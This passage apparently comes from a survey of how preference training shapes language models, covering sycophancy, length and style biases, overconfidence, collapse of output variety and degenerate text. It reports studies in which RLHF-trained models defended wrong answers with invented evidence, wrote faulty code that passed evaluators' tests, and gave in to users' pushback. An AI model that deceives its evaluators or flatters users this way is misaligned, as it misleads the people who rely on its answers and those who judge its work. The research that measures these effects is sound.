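Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT, and much of it was in the pretrained models. The largest rise after SFT came in OLMo 3's final reinforcement learning stage, which increased agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

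But three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. Averaging over models hides this. The effect seems to depend on the particular preference data, and Blank and colleagues had independently found that OLMo 3's pairs teach sycophancy. (How they do so, when the pairs look mostly neutral, is a question about how training spreads between prompts.)

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity in the models that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and scored the training data by how strongly it produced this pattern. SFT examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. They concluded that SFT exposes models to far more sycophancy than preference training does.

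This comparison is less persuasive than the table because preference training acts on the difference between two responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did lean towards agreement, though usually too weakly to show up in the tests.

SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data for these three models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. If it is large, human labels could be an important cause of sycophancy in open models even if those models don't become more sycophantic during their own preference training.

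Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, prompts written to elicit unwarranted agreement. Their rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a paragraph about the user before the prompt raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently train models to resist this pressure, although the results don't show which stage of training produces the resistance.

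### Length

Longer responses tend to win comparisons, and models trained on those comparisons tend to write longer responses. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared the rewards of responses of similar length from before and after RLHF, and found that most of the rise in reward came from a shift towards longer responses.

Suppose that before training, 80% of responses are short, with an average reward of 1.0, and 20% are long, with an average reward of 2.0. The overall average is 1.2. After training, 20% are short and average 1.1, and 80% are long and average 2.1, so the overall average is 1.9. Responses of a given length have improved by 0.1, but the overall average has risen by 0.7. The other 0.6 comes from writing long responses more often.

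Singhal and colleagues also trained models on a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the measured improvement over the SFT model, which is strong evidence that the judges' scores partly reflected length. The extra text may still have been useful.

The KL penalty doesn't necessarily stop responses from getting longer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, ran DPO over several rounds with new labels and kept the starting model as the reference throughout. In this early run, responses still grew from 161 to 263 tokens (63%). A long answer may incur only a small KL penalty if the starting model already writes some answers of that length.

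Newer reward models still give higher scores for extra text. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, took 424 sentences from research papers, each containing a clause that began with "rather than". They had four reward models from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series score each sentence with the clause, without it, and with a different clause of the same length in its place. All four scored the full sentence higher than the shortened one, and the substitute clause produced between 54% and 70% of that gain. Some of the substitute's effect may come from its content, but it was an arbitrary addition to a sentence that was already complete.

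Current models can nevertheless control their length when a prompt specifies it. In the same study, several models had to write a paper of about 6,400 words from a title and abstract. For one set of titles, GPT-4o averaged only 1,473 words, GPT-5.6 Sol 8,453 and GPT-6 Sol 5,861. The test didn't measure how long their answers are when the prompt doesn't specify a length, which is where a bias in the labels would matter most.

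### "Not X but Y" and other habits of style

Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, according to earlier work that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite. They themselves study the habit of saying what something isn't before or after saying what it is, which many readers now associate with AI writing. They counted several forms of it, including "not X but Y", "X, not Y" and above all "X rather than Y".

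The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. The researchers also gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and had them write their own versions. The human-written originals used the phrase 0.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.08 in GPT-4o's versions and 1.98 in GPT-6 Sol's. Claude Opus 5.5, tested on a smaller set of titles, used it 0.75 times. Overuse of the phrase is therefore common to current models from two companies and absent from at least one older model.

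Zamaraeva and colleagues used four public datasets to test whether preference labels reward it. They estimated how much each form changes the odds that a response wins, after correcting for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.24 would raise a 50% chance of winning to 55%.

| Dataset and judge | "rather than" | "instead of" | "not X but Y" | "X, not Y" | "not only … but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
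| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |

People rewarded "rather than" more than the AI judges did. The AI judges slightly disfavoured "not X but Y", so training on their labels should, if anything, make that form rarer. These are correlations, and responses that draw contrasts may also be better argued. The substitute-clause test partly answers this objection, because all four reward models scored the original sentence higher than a version with an equally long clause that drew no contrast.

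Pairwise labels don't capture the effect of repeated exposure, which may explain how readers' own preferences could produce a habit they dislike. A rater who sees one or two contrasts in a response may take them for care or precision. Readers become annoyed when they meet the same device in every paragraph and every document. When two of the researchers read 652 uses of the phrase from 2026 papers without knowing the source, they marked 11.5% and 8.3% as annoying and seldom agreed on which. But the phrase is so frequent that they estimate each of them would find an annoying use in about half of all 2026 papers.

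Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the preference stage directly by having the Tülu 3 model write papers after each stage of its training. For titles from 2026, it used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 times after DPO and 0.21 times at the end. The counts are small, but they give no sign that DPO introduced the habit, even though Tülu 3's preference data mildly rewards the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is commercial developers' private preference data and training objectives, which outsiders can't check.

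They also suggest that the habit is an easy way to appear well calibrated, because a writer who names a stronger claim and then declines to make it can seem careful. In UltraFeedback, the models that wrote the responses received randomly assigned instructions. Telling them to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% compared with telling them to be helpful. Telling them to state an explicit level of confidence had no such effect.

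### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by the probability the model assigned them, take the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

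OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the classic comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.007, which is close to perfect, to 0.074, about ten times as large. Post-training included supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

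The exact solution to the training objective shows why preference training could make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and on questions like this the first answer is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model has no more information than the policy and scores the first answer 1 point higher every time. Ideal training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(2), or 7.39, raising its probability to 0.95. The first answer is still right only 70% of the time. Training has added no information about which answer is right, but the model's probabilities now reflect how strongly training favoured an answer as well as how likely the answer is to be true.

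That affects the probabilities inside the model, but users mostly see the confidence it expresses in words, which the preference labels themselves seem to inflate. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people who labelled preference data were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in reward models, which favoured responses that stated high confidence regardless of their quality. A rater who can't check an answer may reasonably take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, but the more raters do this, the less reliable that sign becomes.

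Even when preference training has distorted an assistant's token probabilities, the assistant can still give a useful estimate of its own reliability when asked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to state their confidence as a number. These numbers were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

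All of these measurements are from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well calibrated the newest models are. Outsiders generally can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on a commercial model, because it requires the version from before post-training. They could repeat it on Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage, and could also measure the effects of SFT and DPO separately.

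### Answers that persuade without being right

If raters reward answers that look right, a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate or more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the two separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The researchers, who knew the right answers, compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They gave human evaluators a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

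After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

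Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% of answers overall. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64%, approval rises to 72%, which looks like a clear improvement to the developer even though the model is still right half the time. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 67% to 56%.

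Wen and colleagues tested the same models before and after preference training, so their evidence that the training caused the change is better than most of the evidence on agreement or style. However, the models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. An expert with several hours would accept fewer wrong answers, but much of the labelling for preference training happens under similar time pressure.

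Sharma and colleagues had found signs of the same weakness by searching for persuasive answers instead of training a model to write them. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 responses from a model told to agree with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these sycophantic responses to plain corrections 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The plain corrections were brief, so the 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for detail.

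People who compared the sycophantic responses with the explained corrections also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, so they weren't choosing out of loyalty to an opinion they had stated. They had no internet access, and some probably believed the misconception too.

The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of the 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic. The figure would have been about 25% for a perfect judge, which always chose a truthful response if there was one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful response but the reward model picked a sycophantic one.

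Users of newer assistants have similar trouble noticing when a reply is slanted in their favour. Stanford reports that participants in the experiments on personal conflicts rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A rater who mistakes that tone for balance will label the slanted reply as the better one.

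## Loss of variety and broken text

Preference training also makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a DPO-trained model wrote two stories about a doctor, both about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Less often, training damages the text itself, and in the worst cases the model repeats a single token. Both problems can occur without showing up in the training loss.

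### How a small majority becomes nearly everyone

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and the reference model writes each half the time. If a share p of raters prefers A, its fitted score is higher by log[p / (1 − p)], and the exact solution to the training objective gives

odds of A over B = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

At β = 1, the model writes A as often as raters prefer it. But *Diverse Preference Learning* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, which raises the odds to the 10th or even the 100th power:

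| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Overweighting the majority is useful if the minority is wrong. If raters pick the better response only 75% of the time because they make mistakes, a model that matched their choices would give the worse response a quarter of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning* accepts some overweighting for this reason. But if the 20% just like a different kind of story, training has removed something they wanted, and the labels don't show whether raters made mistakes or had different tastes.

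### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for a model practically ignoring a minority preference. The paper shows that this can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. In the simplest case, with no KL penalty, if 51% of raters prefer response A to response B, A has a slightly higher reward, and the policy with the highest average reward always writes A.

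A KL penalty prevents this, but it also preserves the reference model's biases. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose 80% of raters prefer B, but the reference model writes A 99 times as often as B. After training, the odds of A are 99 · 0.25, or about 25 to 1, so the model still writes A 96% of the time. A smaller β would give the raters more influence, but it would also wipe out the minority's preferred answer on prompts where the reference model writes both answers about equally often, so no single β gives the right split on every prompt.

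Xiao and colleagues tested how unbalanced reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Usually one response was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is responsible, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

This probably overstates the danger to minority tastes. Any one long response that recommends tea may be far less probable than a short one that recommends coffee, but there are many more ways to word a long response, so the model might still recommend tea half the time.

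Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability. The ideal policy is then proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces the raters' split whatever the reference model's leanings. Without a reference model, however, nothing rules out meaningless strings, which the reward model never learned to score. An OPT-1.3B model trained this way had a perplexity of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. (A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing evenly among seven.)

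Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses that were probable enough under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. They again measured the mismatch on pairs of individual responses, so we can infer little from the result about how often the model expresses each taste.

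### Measured losses

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

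| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not run | not run | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, the 16 responses contained about 3.4 distinct meanings before post-training and 1.8 after. Readers could easily miss this loss, because the wording stayed varied. When the reasoning model wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred its stories to the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons.

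SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to the data. The reasoning model's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from more sources. The reasoning model lost little variety during DPO, but it had little left to lose, so the small loss doesn't show that DPO is harmless. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct model was trained from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. Training on the broader data restored some of the variety that the first round of SFT had removed.

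Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the sampled answers had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a loss of variety is not inevitable, and that some models produce more varied text than the text they are supposed to match. The stage that reduces variety seems to depend on the model and the data.

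Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss again using only correct responses. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good responses. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest occurred because wrong answers had disappeared.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

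The argument about β explains how training magnifies a preference, but not which responses raters prefer. A rival explanation is that raters favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* describes evidence that raters tend to choose the response more probable under the pretrained model, even when the alternative is equally correct.

Suppose this habit adds c · log π_ref(y) to a response's score. The exact solution then becomes

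π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp(quality / β)

If c equals β and all the responses are equally good, training squares the reference probabilities and rescales them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of 0.5. More labels or a more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the raters do have this preference.

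The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different outcomes for equally good responses. These responses keep their original proportions if magnified majorities are the only cause, but the more typical ones become more common and the others rarer if raters also favour familiar text. A developer can check for this preference by testing whether the reference model's probabilities predict the labels on pairs of similar quality.

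*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges also favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. In the paper's own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed how strongly the model favoured predictable writing when acting as a judge. So if a developer uses a model whose writing has become less varied to label data for the next round of training, the labels probably won't favour predictable text much more strongly than before, but any samples the model writes for that round may be less varied.

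### Fewer alternatives for the next round

A model learns from labels only about differences between responses, and a narrowed model produces fewer differences. In the example with an 80% majority, 50% of pairs contain one A and one B before training. After ideal training at β = 0.1, only about one pair in 500,000 does. If the developer later recruits raters who prefer B, those raters will almost never see a B response.

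*PRISM* (2026), a sampling paper unrelated to the dataset of the same name, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. Once the samples collapse, the reward compares only variants of a single solution, and the policy stops improving.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, measured how much variety a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had left after GRPO. The model answered questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, and the reward had four parts for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer. Two responses counted as different only if they earned different rewards on at least one part. The share of three-response groups containing any difference fell from 45.4% before training to 10.8% after GRPO. These were task rewards, not human preferences, but GRPO cannot use a group of identical rewards of either kind.

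Their alternative, vector policy optimization (VPO), has the model write three answers in one response. VPO then draws many random weightings of the five rewards, finds the best of the three answers under each weighting, and uses the average of these best scores as the reward, so the model scores higher by writing answers with different strengths. With VPO, 85.3% of groups contained a difference. Part of this result comes from the format, since the model can see its first answer when it writes the second, whereas GRPO's three answers were independent.

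Raising the sampling temperature after training did not make up for the loss. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues scored the best of 30 answers at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5. On the same kind of question, GRPO's score rose from 0.767 to 0.788 and VPO's from 0.847 to 0.865, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.08. On a second task, the gap shrank from 0.034 to 0.014.

VPO was much less useful with preference scores. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried it with a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately. These scores nearly always rose and fell together, so the three answers had few trade-offs to cover. VPO's best of 50 answers scored about the same as GRPO's (0.776 against 0.779), and a single VPO answer scored no better than before training.

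### Giving variety its own weight

Developers can also change the objective itself. The KL penalty consists of two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the policy writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward therefore encourages variety and discourages these improbable responses, with the same weight, β, on both effects.

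*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes a method called Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy its own weight. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same formula in a different notation. If τ is the weight on entropy divided by the weight on cross-entropy, the ideal policy is

π_τ(y | x) ∝ π*(y | x)^(1/τ)

In DPO, the only change is to multiply the trained model's log-probabilities by τβ instead of β, while the reference model's are still multiplied by β. With an 80% majority and β = 0.1, setting τ to 2 lowers the majority's share from 99.9999% to 99.9%, and setting it to 10 brings the share back to 80%.

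This works like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every position, so a long response has many chances to go wrong. τ preserves the order of whole responses by probability, so garbled text stays among the least probable.

*Diverse Preference Learning* compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than plain temperature on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. When the comparison included sampling methods that drop unlikely tokens, it was best on six of the nine. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it did 10% better than standard DPO and 4% better than DPO at a higher temperature. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO was best.

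Omura and colleagues mostly went in the other direction and reduced entropy. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, three times for each setting:

| τ | Entropy at T = 1 | HumanEval (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 29.6 | 60.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 30.7 | 60.2 |
| 1 (standard DPO) | 1.32 | 28.8 | 59.6 |

A slightly narrower model gave better answers, though the gains were small. A τ of 1.1 helped on programming problems only when the model had more than 100 attempts. In both papers, the best setting depends on the use. Some narrowing helps if users will see a single answer. A larger τ is worth trying if a program will pick the best of many attempts, or if the developer needs varied samples for another round of labels.

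### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on relative gains, training can also lower the probability of the response that raters chose. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose the chosen and the rejected response each start with a probability of 0.20. Here are two possible outcomes of training at β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss |
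|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.596 | 0.489 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |

In both outcomes, the chosen response has become 100 times more likely relative to the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second, the model writes the chosen response half as often as before, and 90% of its responses are ones nobody compared.

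One cause is the softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rejected response uses the third. A gradient step that lowers the third token's log-probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token becomes less likely even though no label counted against it, and so does the chosen response if it uses that token. The most probable token gains the probability that the other two lose, which also reduces variety.

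Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, credit this "squeezing" effect to Ren and Sutherland, and the term "likelihood displacement" to Razin and colleagues. Razin and colleagues could predict which datasets might cause displacement from how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses were. Li and colleagues consider displacement routine and not harmful in itself, and they study what happens when it goes much further.

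### A shift that the loss barely registers

At each position, the network's output layer computes the logits from a final internal vector called the hidden state. Li and colleagues compared hidden states before and after preference training and found that much of the change was a single shift in the same direction at every position and for every prompt, in both chosen and rejected responses.

A ranking loss does little to limit such a shift. Suppose the average log-probability per token falls from −2 to −22 for the chosen response and from −2.5 to −23.5 for the rejected one. The gap between them grows from 0.5 to 1.5, which improves the ranking, but each token of the chosen response is now, on average, about 500 million times less probable. In four of their runs, the shift alone lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 nats (natural-log units) per token, while the gap between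 them changed by less than 3.

The lost probability must move to other tokens. If the shift raises one token's logit more than the others, that token eventually overtakes the one the original model would have written, and the model repeats it endlessly. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses about driving decisions, ranked by how severe their consequences would be. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repetitions of the rare token "textt".

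The same thing happened to 14 of the 17 base models trained with this loss, although some needed up to six times as much training. Twelve settled on a single token. The other two cycled through forms of one word, "collision" in one case and "crash" in the other.

Further experiments show that the shift causes the collapse. When Li and colleagues added it to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model, that copy collapsed too, while random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's logits, the share of degenerate samples on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

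### Why standard DPO stayed intact

The loss in these runs scores a response by its average log-probability per token, whereas DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole response. With either loss, training nearly stops widening the gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses once β times that gap reaches about 5. With the per-token loss at β = 0.12, this happens at a gap of 5 / 0.12, or about 42 nats per token. With DPO at β = 0.1, it happens at a total gap of 50 nats, which is only about 0.3 nats per token for a response of average length.

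Li and colleagues compared the losses by training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO, which also averages over tokens but normally uses a much larger β, lies in between. The last column shows how often a public reward model preferred the trained model's samples to the original model's:

| Loss | Amount of training | Gap sought per token | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
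| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's protection comes from the small gap it targets. The first SimPO run had a different kind of damage, with samples that were strings of unrelated words. They rarely repeated themselves, so a check for repetition does not detect the problem.

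Most of these runs started from a pretrained model, whereas developers normally do SFT first. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with SimPO after SFT, using the settings from SimPO's creators, it won 63% of comparisons with the SFT model. After three times as much training, it won only 34%, but it still had not collapsed onto one token.

### Better ranking, worse samples

Developers often monitor preference training by checking how well the model ranks pairs it hasn't seen. Across 17 of the UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked unseen pairs better wrote samples that the reward models scored lower. The rank correlation was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with another. Li and colleagues found that the models that ranked best had moved the most probability away from tokens that were likely under the original model. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between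 such runs, and developers need to read samples as well. However, the runs used different losses and settings, so the correlations don't show that every improvement in ranking makes text worse.

The shift can give early warning of collapse, and measuring it requires only the model's checkpoints from before and during training. In seven of nine models, the token that eventually took over was among the eight tokens the shift raised most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps before.

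Li and colleagues also prevented the collapse in four models by penalising the shift and keeping it out of part of the loss, and ranking accuracy barely fell. With the more common remedy, an extra term that rewards the probability of the chosen response, 71% of the lost probability still went to one token in a long Llama-2 run, although only 2% of samples were degenerate. On ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, Li and colleagues' method won 65% of comparisons with the original model, about the same as standard DPO. It is therefore mainly useful for losses that rank whole lists of responses, which also teach the model the order among the rejected ones.

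## Changes that spread to unrelated prompts

The covariance result leaves out how training on one prompt changes the responses to others, which depend on the same parameters. Take one DPO step, with learning rate η, on a pair of responses to a prompt x. To a first approximation, it changes the log-probability of any response y′ to any other prompt x′ by

η · β · w · ∇log π(y′ | x′) · [∇log π(chosen | x) − ∇log π(rejected | x)]

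The bracket is the direction in which the pair moves the parameters, and the gradient before it is the direction that would raise the probability of y′ fastest. If the two directions overlap, y′ becomes more likely, even though it wasn't part of any comparison. With billions of parameters, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a single pair has little effect on unrelated prompts. But small overlaps can add up if they recur across thousands of pairs.

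### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most public example is ChatGPT's overuse of words like "goblin" and "gremlin", which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that its tone was oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked its responses for pet phrases. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed harmless, but mentions of these creatures rose again with GPT-5.4.

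ChatGPT then let users choose a personality. One of them, Nerdy, used a system prompt to make ChatGPT a playful mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Those shares imply that the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

The system prompt partly explains this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score outputs with either word higher. By the covariance result, training should therefore make these words more common. The Codex comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or a playful style that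 happened to include them.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If a hypothetical model initially mentioned goblins in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of other responses, a tenfold rise would take these rates to 10% and 0.1%. Training would produce roughly this pattern if it raised the logits of creature words by a similar amount everywhere, because adding a constant to an unlikely token's logit multiplies its probability by about the same factor in any context.

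OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs then strengthened the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
3. The model writes the tic more often when it generates new responses.
4. The developer puts some of those responses into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns the tic by imitation as well, and becomes more likely to produce it.

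Preference data can pass on a tic in the same way. If each generation of models doubled how often a word appeared and passed on the full increase, a word that began in 0.1% of responses would reach 0.8% after three generations. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when the count excluded Nerdy responses.

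The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the habit came from that reward. The company also does not say whether it fitted the reward to pairwise comparisons, so this is evidence about rewards in general. The habit was also unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word "goblin", while a tendency such as readiness to back down can't be found by searching for a word.

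### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In the goblin case, some of the rewarded responses contained the tic. But in an August 2026 study, Blank and colleagues found a behaviour that models picked up from preference pairs with almost no examples of it.

Researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning.

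Little in the 260,000 preference pairs seems to teach this. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one has higher quality. An AI judge rated how far each response endorsed the user's view, and found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Responses were usually chosen if they endorsed a true premise and rejected if they endorsed a false one. If training on a prompt changed only the model's responses to that prompt, these labels should have made the model slightly less sycophantic.

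Blank and colleagues then trained the SFT model on each half of the data separately. Training on the half that GPT-4.1 had judged raised the rate to 21%. Training on the other half, in which Qwen3 32B's response was always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it to 35%, or 38% according to the paper's detailed results. When they swapped the labels in this second half, so that Qwen3 0.6B's response was always the preferred one, the rate was 0.6%.

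The swap also made the model worse in general. It answered 39% of the full set of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the model trained with the original labels, partly because it wrote long answers that the test cut off. But it almost always gave a readable answer in the sycophancy test, so the cut-offs don't explain the 0.6%.

### What the two source models pass on

Qwen3 32B itself gives in to 13.6% of these objections, and Qwen3 0.6B to only 0.6%. Blank and colleagues argue that the trained model picks up the difference. Suppose one model, C, writes every chosen response, and another, R, writes every rejected one. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

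p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) · p_R(y₁)]

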